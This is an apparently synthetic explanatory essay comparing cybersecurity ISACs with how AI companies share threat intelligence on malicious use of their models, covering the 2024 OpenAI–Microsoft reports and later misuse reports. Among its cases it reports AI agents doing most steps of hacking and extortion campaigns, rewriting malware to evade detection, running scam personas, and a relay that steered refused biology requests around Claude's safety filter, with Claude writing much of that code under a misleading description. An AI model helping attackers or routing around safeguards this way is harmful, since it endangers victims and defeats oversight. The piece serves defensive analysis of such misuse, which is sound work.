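# Sharing threat intelligence on malicious AI use, compared with cybersecurity information sharing and analysis centers

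## How threat-intelligence sharing works in security centers and at AI companies

Threat-intelligence sharing means organizations telling one another what they have learned about the people attacking them. In cybersecurity, the best-known channel is the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body through which organizations in one sector, such as banks or hospitals, exchange warnings. ISACs date from the late 1990s. Companies that build large AI models have a related problem but have been dealing with it for much less time. Criminals and state-backed groups use the models to write scam messages, fix malicious code and run propaganda accounts, and the companies have begun to publish some of what they find and share some of it with one another. The ISACs' record is the closest precedent these companies have, though how much of it applies depends on how similar the two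 activities are.

Threat intelligence here means information about who is attacking or abusing a system, how they do it and how to recognize them. These attackers and abusers, whether criminal or state-backed, are called threat actors. In *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) reserve the term "threat intelligence" for material that an analyst has interpreted and put in context, and call the raw material "threat information". The distinction rarely matters below.

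An indicator is a technical trace that others can search for, such as the internet domain that an infected attachment contacts when someone opens it. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) describe how the actor works, from the general approach down to the fine detail. For example, a gang might take the public attendee list of a conference, pick out the people who work in accounts departments and email them an infected file. A bank can block the domain as soon as it hears of it, but the gang can register another the same afternoon. Changing the method takes the gang more work, so the description stays useful longer. However, a firewall can't block a method, so a person has to read the description and decide what to do about it.

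The argument for sharing either kind is that one organization's detection becomes another's prevention, a phrase that Johnson and colleagues credit to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security.

### Where ISACs came from and who pays for them

ISACs began as a US government idea. In 1998, President Bill Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which called on government and industry to defend the country's critical infrastructure together against cyberattack. The financial industry responded in 1999 with the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC). *Statement of Roger W. Ferguson, Jr* (Ferguson, 1999) gave it the Federal Reserve's public backing. The center's chief executive called it a "virtual neighborhood watch" when he spoke to the Senate in *Testimony of Bill Nelson* (Nelson, 2018).

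FS-ISAC was small at first. American Banker's *Firm Hired by Banks, Brokers Wards Off Hackers* describes a 2000 alert about a new denial-of-service attack, which the center's watch staff sent by fax, pager or email to more than 300 security officers and network administrators. At the end of 2003, the center served about 80 of the sector's 30,000 institutions, according to the US Treasury's *Announcement of the Next Generation Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center* (2003). The Treasury made a one-time $2 million purchase of the center's services to rebuild its technology so that it could reach all 30,000, and expected members' fees to cover the center's costs by the end of fiscal 2005. Basic membership became free, and the three paid levels cost $750, $10,000 and $50,000. FS-ISAC had grown to about 7,000 member organizations by the time of Nelson's testimony, and other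 sectors had built their own centers.

Large members pay more than small ones. FS-ISAC sets annual dues by a firm's exposure to cyber risk, judged on criteria such as assets, revenue and clearing customers, according to its *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023). Its largest members get unlimited logins to the alert platform, while smaller ones get 25 or ten and pay extra for the automated feed, according to its list of benefits. Health-ISAC, by contrast, gives all members the same benefits and has charged between $2,400 and $95,000 a year, depending on revenue. CI-ISAC, an Australian center for critical infrastructure, also charges by size, from $1,500 to $45,000 in 2026, and gives all members the same core services.

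The centers' published criteria for setting dues cover a member's size or exposure, but not how much it reports. Under those criteria, a bank that sends in fifty warnings a year would owe the same dues as a bank of the same size that sends none.

### One phishing email, from the first bank to the others

Here is an example of the route a warning takes. The email is invented, but the steps come from FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022.

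An accounts clerk at a regional bank receives an email about a conference she attended, with a file attached. She finds it odd and reports it. The bank's security team opens the file on an isolated machine and records the sender's address, the subject line, the domain the malware tries to contact, and the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents that identifies the file. The team also notices that everyone who received the email had attended the same conference.

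The bank now has to decide whether to tell anyone. Submission is voluntary at every tier, and the bank's lawyers may want to trim the details first. If the bank decides to report, it can post to SHARE, the center's alert platform, or send the report by email or directly to the center's analysts. The report must concern something that the bank, another financial institution or a supplier experienced. A publicly available news story belongs in the members' chat and does not count as a submission unless the member can tie it to events at its own firm.

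The bank also chooses how widely the report may be shared, using the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines the labels in the current version, 2.0, roughly as follows.

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it, such as the people present at a meeting |
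| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People inside the recipient's organization who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients who need it to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partners in the wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

FS-ISAC treats an unlabelled report as AMBER. Its 2022 rules let members share AMBER material with their own staff and contracted service providers, but don't mention clients. The rules also use the older name WHITE for CLEAR. The labels have no legal force in themselves, as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, points out, but FS-ISAC makes them binding by contract. Members accept the rules when they join, and the restrictions on RED and AMBER material still bind them after they leave.

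At the center, software verifies the sender's identity, extracts the indicators and compares them with earlier reports and commercial databases. Analysts then assess the submission and turn it into an alert, leaving out the bank's name unless the bank has explicitly agreed to be named. This protects the bank from embarrassment and probably makes it more willing to report. But Johnson and colleagues write that readers have less confidence in an unknown source and, when two anonymous reports agree, may be unable to tell whether two banks saw the same thing or both reports came from one bank.

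The alert goes out both as prose for people to read and as a machine-readable feed. For the feed, the industry uses two standards that began as specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security. OASIS (2021), a standards body, published the current version of both, 2.1, in June 2021. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a language for describing threats. It has one kind of object for concepts such as a campaign or an indicator, another for observed facts such as a file or an internet address, and a third for the relationships between them. OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)* works through an imaginary attack on a bank, in which a campaign is linked to a threat actor, the actor to a piece of malware, and the malware to the domain it communicates with. Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is the protocol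 by which one computer requests new STIX objects from another and receives them over an encrypted web connection.

At a second bank, which subscribes to the feed, a firewall may block the domain before any employee has read the alert. At a third, an analyst reads the alert, searches the mail logs for the subject line and finds two copies of the email, one of them opened. A fourth bank has malware specialists, who examine the sample, find two more domains and send these back to the center. The first bank then learns something about its own attacker that it could not have worked out alone. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar scenario, and it is the strongest argument for sharing, because the bank that had the sample lacked the skill to find the other domains.

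But the domain may belong to an innocent business whose website the gang hijacked. In that case, the first bank has caused other banks to block it, and someone needs to issue a correction. Some institutions may also hear nothing about the domain. FS-ISAC has a class of participant for small US community banks and credit unions that stay off the member platforms and have chosen only to receive intelligence, and only when it is critical to the whole sector.

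FS-ISAC has staff who liaise with US and British cybersecurity agencies, but its rules allow them to share members' information, such as the first bank's email, only with the originator's explicit permission and without naming the originator. The rules also bar regulators and supervisors from the center's channels, except for authorized staff who need the information for purposes such as protecting their own agency's systems. A bank would hesitate to describe a break-in if its own supervisor could see the report.

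FS-ISAC does offer members one mild incentive to report, though it mostly appeals to people who already care about reporting. Members can apply to join the regional committees that set the sector's cyber threat level, and FS-ISAC considers applicants' sharing activity as well as their expertise.

### What an AI company can and cannot see

A bank first sees an email attack when the email arrives, but an AI company may have seen someone write it. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that threat actors typically misuse OpenAI's models in a middle phase, after they have acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they send out the finished message or malware. Email and internet providers see the earlier phase, and social networks see the later one.

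The company can see the account's registration details, the billing details if the user pays, the address from which the user connects and when they are active. Most importantly, it has the prompts, including anything the user pastes in, and the model's answers. Small details can help identify an actor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a set of accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China, rather than the traditional ones used in Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland office hours.

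AI companies can sometimes also see how attackers manage their operations. The same publication covers a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that posed as a dating service for Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to produce daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to extract. In isolated cases, users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". This is unusually good TTP material, in the actors' own words, that a bank could not get from a phishing email.

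An AI company can't see what happens to text after it leaves the service, including what reaches the victim's inbox or what leaves their bank account. The scammers' inputs suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could verify neither figure. A bank can count the money that left the account but may know almost nothing about who took it.

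An operation may continue out of a company's sight after its model refuses to help. OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT declined, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports also suggested that the operators ran AI models on their own machines, where no outside provider would have a record of the prompts. OpenAI might never have known about this if the user had not returned. Actors also spread their work across services, so each provider sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of actors who appeared to use several models, including a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video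 prompts apparently meant for other companies' systems.

The part of a group's activity that an AI company sees may look harmless. SweetSpecter, a group that OpenAI suspects is based in China, asked ChatGPT which content management systems were popular abroad and how people build internet-wide scanners, questions a student might also ask. OpenAI discovered the group's accounts after an outside source warned it in May 2024 that SweetSpecter was sending infected attachments to OpenAI employees. Investigators examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it too. A tip also led OpenAI to the accounts of CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

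This is good evidence that AI companies need indicators from others, perhaps more than banks do, since a phishing email at least looks suspicious to the bank that receives it. Sharing indicators can also expose an AI company's own users, because the accounts and prompts it would report belong to them, and a few of them may turn out to be innocent. A bank that reports a phisher's domain exposes none of its customers.

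### Four channels

An AI company that has found something can send it in four directions.

An AI company can publish what it learns about misuse. A public report is available to everyone, including small firms that no private group would think to invite, and outsiders can check its reasoning. Threat actors can also read it and may change their methods in response, so companies have reason to withhold details that would show how they detect misuse. Published reports therefore tend to contain more tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) and accounts of incidents than indicators that defenders could immediately load into a firewall.

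The second channel is private exchange between companies, which is the closest equivalent to an ISAC. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, made an agreement in 2025 to share information this way. A company can pass on account details and live indicators that it would not publish, but outsiders have little way to judge what happens. In 2024, OpenAI wrote of its work on election-related operations that it had shared threat intelligence with "industry partners and relevant stakeholders", a description that does not specify who received what.

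One exchange from that year was documented publicly. In August 2024 Microsoft published web domains that it attributed to STORM-2035, an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI used the report to find related ChatGPT accounts, saw that the same people were generating posts for X and Instagram, and told other companies. Meta, which owns Instagram, then confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at users in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two operations before. As in the bank example, each of the three companies held information that was more useful when combined with what the others knew. OpenAI is describing its own success, but Microsoft's report and Meta's confirmation were both public.

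A tip goes to one party who can act on it, such as the target of an attack or the platform that hosts the fake accounts. The warning about SweetSpecter was a tip to OpenAI, which was the target. A tip requires no membership or common data format, but the recipient must read and believe it. It helps only the recipient unless the recipient passes it on.

Reports to government are the fourth channel. Police can seize servers and arrest people, while an AI company can do little more than close accounts. Agencies can also warn the public, as the FBI did about a fake service for recovering scam losses whose operators were found using ChatGPT. Companies may still hesitate to report, because describing how criminals used a product also reveals how its safeguards failed. Banks keep supervisors out of FS-ISAC's channels for much the same reason.

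When members pool information, some can free-ride, benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing themselves. Johnson and colleagues mention in passing that many organizations only consume indicators, and that those that publish their own often have more advanced security.

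## The February 2024 reports by OpenAI and Microsoft

In one of the first public cases of AI companies exchanging threat intelligence, free-riding was hardly a worry because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. On February 14, 2024, the two companies each published an account of five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) is a short announcement with one sentence on what each group did. For technical detail, OpenAI refers readers to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), which is several times longer. The two posts share some passages almost word for word, so they are better read as one account in two parts than as two independent sources.

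### What each company knew

Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, including 160 nation-state actors and 50 ransomware groups, by following the online identities and servers they use. It noticed activity on infrastructure that it already attributed to the five groups and told OpenAI. OpenAI could then look for matching accounts on its own service, examine what their owners had been doing and close them. Neither post specifies what data the companies exchanged, such as internet addresses or email accounts.

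OpenAI needed this kind of help because many of the requests were unremarkable, and Microsoft needed its own records because its new policy banned particular groups. Satter's *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran*, a Reuters story from the same day, quotes Microsoft vice president Tom Burt as saying that the company did not want the groups it tracks to have the technology, whether or not they had broken a law or the terms of service. A company can enforce a rule against writing malware by looking at what users ask for. But a question about radar imaging doesn't reveal that the user works for Russian military intelligence, so to enforce a ban on that group, the company has to know which accounts belong to it.

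The ban did not cover Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where the same groups could presumably look up much of the same material. Burt defended the stricter rule for AI by saying the technology was new and very powerful.

It is less clear who read the prompts. Microsoft describes the groups' requests in more detail than OpenAI does and says it observed some of them itself. It may have seen them through its own AI services, which used OpenAI's models, or OpenAI may have shared them with Microsoft. If OpenAI shared them, then information passed in both directions and included what users had typed, which is much more sensitive than a list of hostile servers.

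### The five groups

Microsoft names state-linked groups after weather, with one kind of weather for each country. Other security companies use names of their own, some of which appear in the second column.

| Microsoft's name | Other names | State link, according to Microsoft | What the group used the models for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | Aquatic Panda, RedHotel | China | Researching companies and security tools, debugging code, writing scripts and likely phishing text |
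| Salmon Typhoon | APT4, Maverick Panda | China | Translating technical papers, asking about intelligence agencies and prominent people, fixing code, learning how to hide processes on a computer |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guards | Writing phishing emails, developing apps and websites, learning how malware avoids detection |
| Emerald Sleet | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima | North Korea | Finding defense experts, reading up on known software flaws, basic scripting, drafting likely phishing text |
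| Forest Blizzard | APT28, Fancy Bear | Russia, military intelligence (GRU) | Researching satellite communications and radar imaging, basic scripting |

The groups mostly used the models for their usual work. Emerald Sleet had spent 2023 posing as universities and non-profit organizations in emails to experts on North Korea, hoping that they would reply with their views on policy. It used the models to find more such experts and to draft text for them. Crimson Sandstorm generated one email made to look as if it came from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website that the attackers had built. Microsoft says only that the satellite and radar technologies Forest Blizzard asked about "may pertain" to military operations in Ukraine.

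Salmon Typhoon seemed to be trying the models out. Microsoft compares many of the group's questions to ordinary search engine use. When it asked for help with code that looked malicious, the model refused.

### How much the models helped

Both companies concluded that the groups had gained little. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4, its best model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber tasks beyond what people could already do with public non-AI tools. Microsoft found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored, and no particularly novel techniques. Burt told Satter that the hackers were using the technology "like any other user".

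OpenAI's conclusion rests mainly on earlier tests in which outside security experts tried to misuse GPT-4. The five cases were consistent with those tests but could not have established the conclusion alone. Microsoft called the five a sample, chosen to represent the techniques it thought the industry should track. Neither Burt nor Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, would tell Satter how much activity there had been or how many accounts the companies had suspended. The search method probably also skewed the sample, because a search that starts from servers Microsoft already knows about will find known groups careless enough to use them but miss newcomers and anyone who opened a fresh account from a clean address.

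The finding was reasonable for early 2024, but later cases went much further. In a 2025 espionage campaign, for example, attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code as an autonomous operator, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026).

### A common vocabulary for AI misuse

Microsoft also wanted other defenders to be able to record such cases in the same terms. Security analysts already share a catalogue called ATT&CK, in which MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, lists and numbers attackers' techniques. MITRE also keeps ATLAS, a knowledge base for people who protect AI systems, and had expanded ATLAS's coverage of generative AI with Microsoft's help a few months earlier (MITRE, 2023). Microsoft now proposed adding nine AI-related tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) to ATT&CK or ATLAS.

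Each label combines "LLM" (large language model) with a familiar part of an attack. "LLM-informed reconnaissance" means asking a model about technologies or their possible weaknesses. "LLM-supported social engineering" covers translating and drafting messages to win a target's trust. The remaining seven cover scripting, software development, vulnerability research, designing malicious payloads, avoiding detection, getting around security features such as two-factor authentication, and planning the tools for an operation.

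The list is rough and doesn't fully match Microsoft's profiles of the five groups. The profiles use only five of the nine labels, and the other four cover misuse that Microsoft thought possible or had seen elsewhere. The profiles also use two labels that aren't on the list, one for commands that an attacker runs after breaking in and one for technical translation.

More seriously, the categories overlap. Microsoft classified Emerald Sleet's questions about a publicly known flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool as vulnerability research. Later that year, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) applied the same scheme to the group of that name, which had targeted OpenAI employees, but classified questions about specific known flaws as reconnaissance. Microsoft's definitions allow either choice. Two companies using these categories could therefore count different things as reconnaissance, and their totals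 might not be comparable.

OpenAI was still sorting cases into these categories in June 2025. MITRE also began classifying attackers' use of AI. On March 11, 2024, less than a month after the two posts, it created an ATT&CK entry for attackers who obtain AI tools. The copy in Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites both companies' posts. That single entry covers reconnaissance, scripting, phishing and payloads. Two years later, MITRE added a narrower entry, *Query Public AI Services* (2026). One of its examples is Emerald Sleet, which it lists as Kimsuky, using models to find think tanks and experts.

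Separate labels for AI may not have been necessary for most purposes. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK's general categories, and all 13,873 of their observations fit. For example, an attacker who has a model write a phishing email is still phishing. But they could not use those categories to record that a model had linked the stages of an attack and chosen the next step on its own, and Microsoft's nine labels have no category for that either.

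### The promise to notify other providers

Microsoft published four principles alongside its findings. Under three of them, it would act against threat actors on its own services, exchange information regularly with others in the field, and tell the public, "as appropriate", what it had done. The principle most relevant to sharing between rivals is that when Microsoft detects a threat actor using another company's AI, it "will promptly notify the service provider and share relevant data". The other company can then check the finding and act under its own policies.

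As written, Microsoft's commitment to warn other AI providers is stronger than the one a bank makes to FS-ISAC. It also allows free-riding, since a provider that never shared anything with Microsoft would still be entitled to a warning. The commitment added little work for Microsoft, which was already tracking these groups to protect its other products and would only have to send the other provider an email.

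No one can hold Microsoft to its promise to notify other AI companies promptly and share relevant data. Microsoft decides which data are relevant and what counts as prompt, and it did not promise to publish how many notices it sends. Outsiders therefore have no regular way to learn whether a direct competitor such as Google has ever received one. OpenAI made a looser promise to "regularly exchange information" with industry partners and other stakeholders, which does not oblige it to warn any particular company.

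The principle is needed because attackers spread their work across providers. In early 2025, OpenAI described operations, apparently from China, that had used or tried to use both OpenAI's models and those of another American AI lab.

### Criticism at the time

In *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that the companies could only have found out about the hackers' use of AI by spying on chatbot sessions. Some of his readers disagreed. One compared the monitoring to an email provider's spam filter, and another suggested that the companies might have spotted the hackers by other means and looked at their chats only afterwards.

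Microsoft's post largely supports the second reader, since the search began with known infrastructure. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because someone or some program had to examine the conversation to learn that a user had drafted an email to lure feminists to a website.

Schneier returned to the subject that June with Barath Raghavan in *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, published on Schneier on Security. They argue that expecting monitoring doesn't stop it from being spying, because people expect it as a result of their standards having slipped. Fisheries scientists made a similar mistake when each generation treated the depleted stocks at the start of its career as normal. Schneier and Raghavan want regulators to set limits based on what a healthy system looks like. This matters for sharing as well as monitoring, because neither company's post describes any limit on what one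 may tell the other about its users.

Other critics blamed the companies for creating the problem. In an Associated Press story, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (Bajak, 2024), Amit Yoran of the security firm Tenable says that hackers were bound to use the models once companies had released them. Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, asks why Microsoft was selling defensive tools when it could have been making the models themselves more secure. This criticism has some merit, and Microsoft's post does mention one of its own security products, Copilot for Security. OpenAI's post partly answers the criticism by saying that the company uses what it learns from abuse in later safeguards. But better safeguards would not have stopped most of what the five groups did, because a model that refused to translate technical papers or find coding errors would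 be much less useful to everyone else.

The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusations as "groundless smears". Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the two posts, because neither company published the infrastructure behind its attributions.

### Partners and rivals

Neither post contains any indicators. Bret Arsenault, Microsoft's chief cybersecurity adviser, hoped the findings would be "useful across industries". Another AI company could learn from them which groups to look for and what those groups tended to ask, and could use the lists of alternative names to connect the cases with its own records. But it would have needed indicators from another source to search its accounts for these particular operators. OpenAI and Microsoft may have shared some privately. In October 2024, OpenAI published indicators for some of the attackers it described, as SC Media noted.

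OpenAI received the full benefit, and Microsoft had unusual reasons to provide it. The two companies competed for some customers, but as an investor Microsoft gained from OpenAI's success. It also sold services built on OpenAI's models, so abuse of those models was partly its problem too. Microsoft wrote that it had passed on what it saw partly to protect "our mutual customers". The companies already had a working security partnership, so they did not have to build trust or negotiate terms from scratch. A bank that warns a competitor through an ISAC has none of these advantages. It spends money on investigating and reporting but gets no share of what the competitor saves.

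The case is good evidence that combining the two kinds of knowledge works, since OpenAI credits Microsoft's information for its action against all five groups, but it is weak evidence that rivals will share information with each other, because Microsoft had a stake in OpenAI. The exchange over the Iranian operation STORM-2035 later in 2024 is slightly better evidence of that, because it also involved Meta, which develops competing models and had no comparable stake. But Meta confirmed who ran an Instagram account, which gave OpenAI no advantage in selling AI. The Frontier Model Forum agreement of 2025 is a harder test, because its members include companies that compete directly to sell AI models.

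## What AI companies' misuse reports since 2024 disclose

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes how a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to someone who was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. The two companies sell competing models, and neither has a financial stake in the other like the one Microsoft had in OpenAI.

The user asked Anthropic's model, Claude, for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed the opposition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The same user also used the template for shop advertising. OpenAI had warned Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on its own platform, which presumably means someone OpenAI had banned was back. Anthropic investigated, removed the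 account and the organization behind it, and built a detector for the pattern.

The posts had not reached any real audience, so the tip probably prevented little harm. It is still better evidence that competitors will help each other than the STORM-2035 exchange is, because OpenAI was helping to protect a competitor's service. But Anthropic doesn't say what the tip contained or how it arrived, and the report mentions no other tip from an AI company.

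Tips of any kind seem to prompt few investigations. The report covers nine influence operations, and Anthropic credits outsiders with starting its investigations into only two of them. The second tip, from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, concerned Russian-directed radio propaganda in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found the other seven operations through its own detection systems and investigations.

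### Three series built on different evidence

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a series of misuse reports. OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns came out in May 2024, three months after its joint announcement with Microsoft. Later reports also covered scams, hacking and fake job applicants. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel that drew relatively small audiences. The newest report is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 8, 2026.

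Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The latest is by far the broadest. Besides hacking, influence operations and scams, it covers surveillance, conventional weapons, biological research and covert distillation, in which a rival developer secretly trains a model on Claude's answers.

Google's series began in January 2025 with "Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI". That November, an update from Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI to work faster and were deploying new kinds of malware, including tools that use AI to change their behavior while running. The group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described more routine gains by attackers in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

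The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Google's Gemini models, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's own research, and break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated. This gives Google evidence that most AI developers lack, because an investigator who finds AI-written malware on a victim's server can learn about the attack regardless of which company's model wrote the malware. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly start with their own users' conversations and investigate from there.

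That May, Google reported an exploit for a zero-day, a software flaw for which no fix yet exists. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company says it believes an attacker developed the exploit with AI, the first such case it has identified. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google says its discovery of the plan "may have prevented that from happening".

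The three companies recognize that their report series complement one another. In June 2025, OpenAI welcomed Google's and Anthropic's reports because it was "only one part" of the world of AI.

### Operations that used several companies' models

The dating-app case in Anthropic's 2026 report shows most clearly why one provider's view may not be enough. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps aimed at users in the US, who believed the profiles were of real people. Claude operated about three-quarters of the profiles. The rest belonged to gig workers, paid by the studio to do what Claude could not, such as appear on live video or follow a user back on social media.

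Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio used other companies' models for other tasks. One suggested replies for the gig workers to send and rated how attractive people's faces were, and another edited profile images.

No provider could easily have recognized the fraud from its share of the work. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed how the studio made money or that it advertised the service as fully human. The company whose model edited the pictures presumably had even less evidence.

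Anthropic banned the accounts, most of which had come through Chinese reselling networks, and warned the other AI labs whose models the studio was using. It published four domains, one internet address, the address of a backend server and the identifiers of two apps. It sent Apple and Google the details that only they could use, including how the apps hid features from app-store reviewers. Without the warning, the other labs might never have connected a customer's image edits to a dating scam. The report doesn't describe how they responded.

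A biological case shows how a request that one company refuses can become a problem for another. In May 2026, an Anthropic safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus, which causes weeks of fever and severe pain. The researchers proposed to alter the virus so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can support vaccine development, but it can also make a virus more dangerous, and the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute.

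Anthropic found a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Because Claude's refusals annoyed these customers, the platform's developer had built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the affected AI labs and government authorities.

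The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the platform's developer was working from new accounts and had changed the system to send biology questions straight to more permissive models. A test run before each release failed if any question that Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer had described to it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

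After that change, more of the worst requests would go to the competitor instead of Anthropic. The competitor might not know that another company had refused them, though such a refusal is often the best sign that something is wrong. The case therefore supports sharing information about refused requests as well as successful misuse. It also shows the limits of a ban, which delayed the operator by only a few days.

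OpenAI has had similar trouble with returning users. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) says it had first written about the Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video tools a year earlier. The operation, apparently run by a marketing company, was now targeting Africa and the UK. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that attackers in OpenAI's cases from October 2025 typically planned their schemes in ChatGPT and then carried them out with other models.

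That pattern may partly reflect what OpenAI can observe. It sees plans made in ChatGPT, which sometimes mention other tools. If an actor planned with a different model and used ChatGPT only to polish an email, OpenAI would have much less reason to suspect that other models were involved.

### Hacking campaigns and the complaint about indicators

Anthropic's 2025 reports describe two operations in which Claude did much of the attacker's work. Anthropic (2025) described the first in August, alongside cases such as a romance-scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards. An extortionist used Claude to find weaknesses, break into networks, steal and analyze data, and write demands tailored to the victims' psychology. Claude also helped decide how to get in and which data to take. The campaign targeted 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers and government bodies, and some demands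 exceeded $500,000, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards*.

The November 2025 report described an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic suspected of working for a state. According to AI CERTs, Anthropic found that its programming tool, Claude Code, had carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps.

Security researchers complained that this report gave defenders no usable indicators, and AI CERTs notes that some urged caution because outsiders had validated little of the account. If the report had listed internet addresses, a company that feared it was a target could have searched its own records for them, and a match would have been independent evidence that the campaign was real. Without them, readers had to take the 90% figure on trust because it came from logs that only Anthropic held.

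Anthropic's 2026 report contains many more technical details. For several hacking groups, it lists the addresses they connected from, the domains they controlled or the Telegram channels they used. For a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites, it prints a sample of the domains and says the full list is available separately. It also gives a hosting-service identifier that ties all the sites to one account.

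The same report contains evidence that some of these details may not stay useful for long. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Because even a small change to a file changes its hash, the group could make a shared list of hashes obsolete without a programmer doing any work.

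The group's methods lasted longer. The group compromised at least three suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi, redirected guests' traffic to its own servers and tried to install malware on their devices. Microsoft had described this technique in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, so a hotel chain that had read Microsoft's account would already have known what kind of attack to look for. Anthropic's report added details of the operators' internal work, including how they chose targets and kept their tools working, and named more malware.

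Most of the hacking in Anthropic's report used familiar methods, namely stolen passwords, known flaws and phishing. Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. AI mainly reduced the labor. In one case, a single French-speaking activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, which were mostly linked to European politics, and built a site where people could look up members of a political movement by name. The descriptions of known methods that existing systems share remain useful even when a model carries out the attack. But defenders have less time to read them, because some of the break-ins took only two or three hours.

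The activist relied only on stolen API keys for a month. These are the credentials that a company's software uses to connect to an AI model. To the provider, such an attack appears to come from the company that owns the key. If the provider quickly shared the account's details as an indicator, others might block that company, itself a victim, as can happen when a website is hijacked.

### An influence campaign seen through its own reports

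OpenAI's October 2026 report covers a Russian operation it calls Dark Clark and an Iranian one it calls Bogus Bylines. The Russian operators appear to have used a fake persona named Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform in Latin America. The center's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of the work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some aimed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names.

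The Russian operators chiefly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior about what they had done, so OpenAI mostly did not see them create propaganda. Such reports can reveal more than the propaganda itself, because they describe aims, methods and supposed successes. However, people who report to a boss have good reason to exaggerate. An investigator can confirm that a newspaper printed a false story by finding it, but a claim about a private meeting may be impossible to check.

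OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. It was the first operation at that level that the company had disrupted. OpenAI banned both groups of accounts and informed the authorities.

A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a system for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. The system's dashboard credited the accounts with millions of views for one official. Anthropic also said it could not verify these numbers, since its only evidence was the operators' own software.

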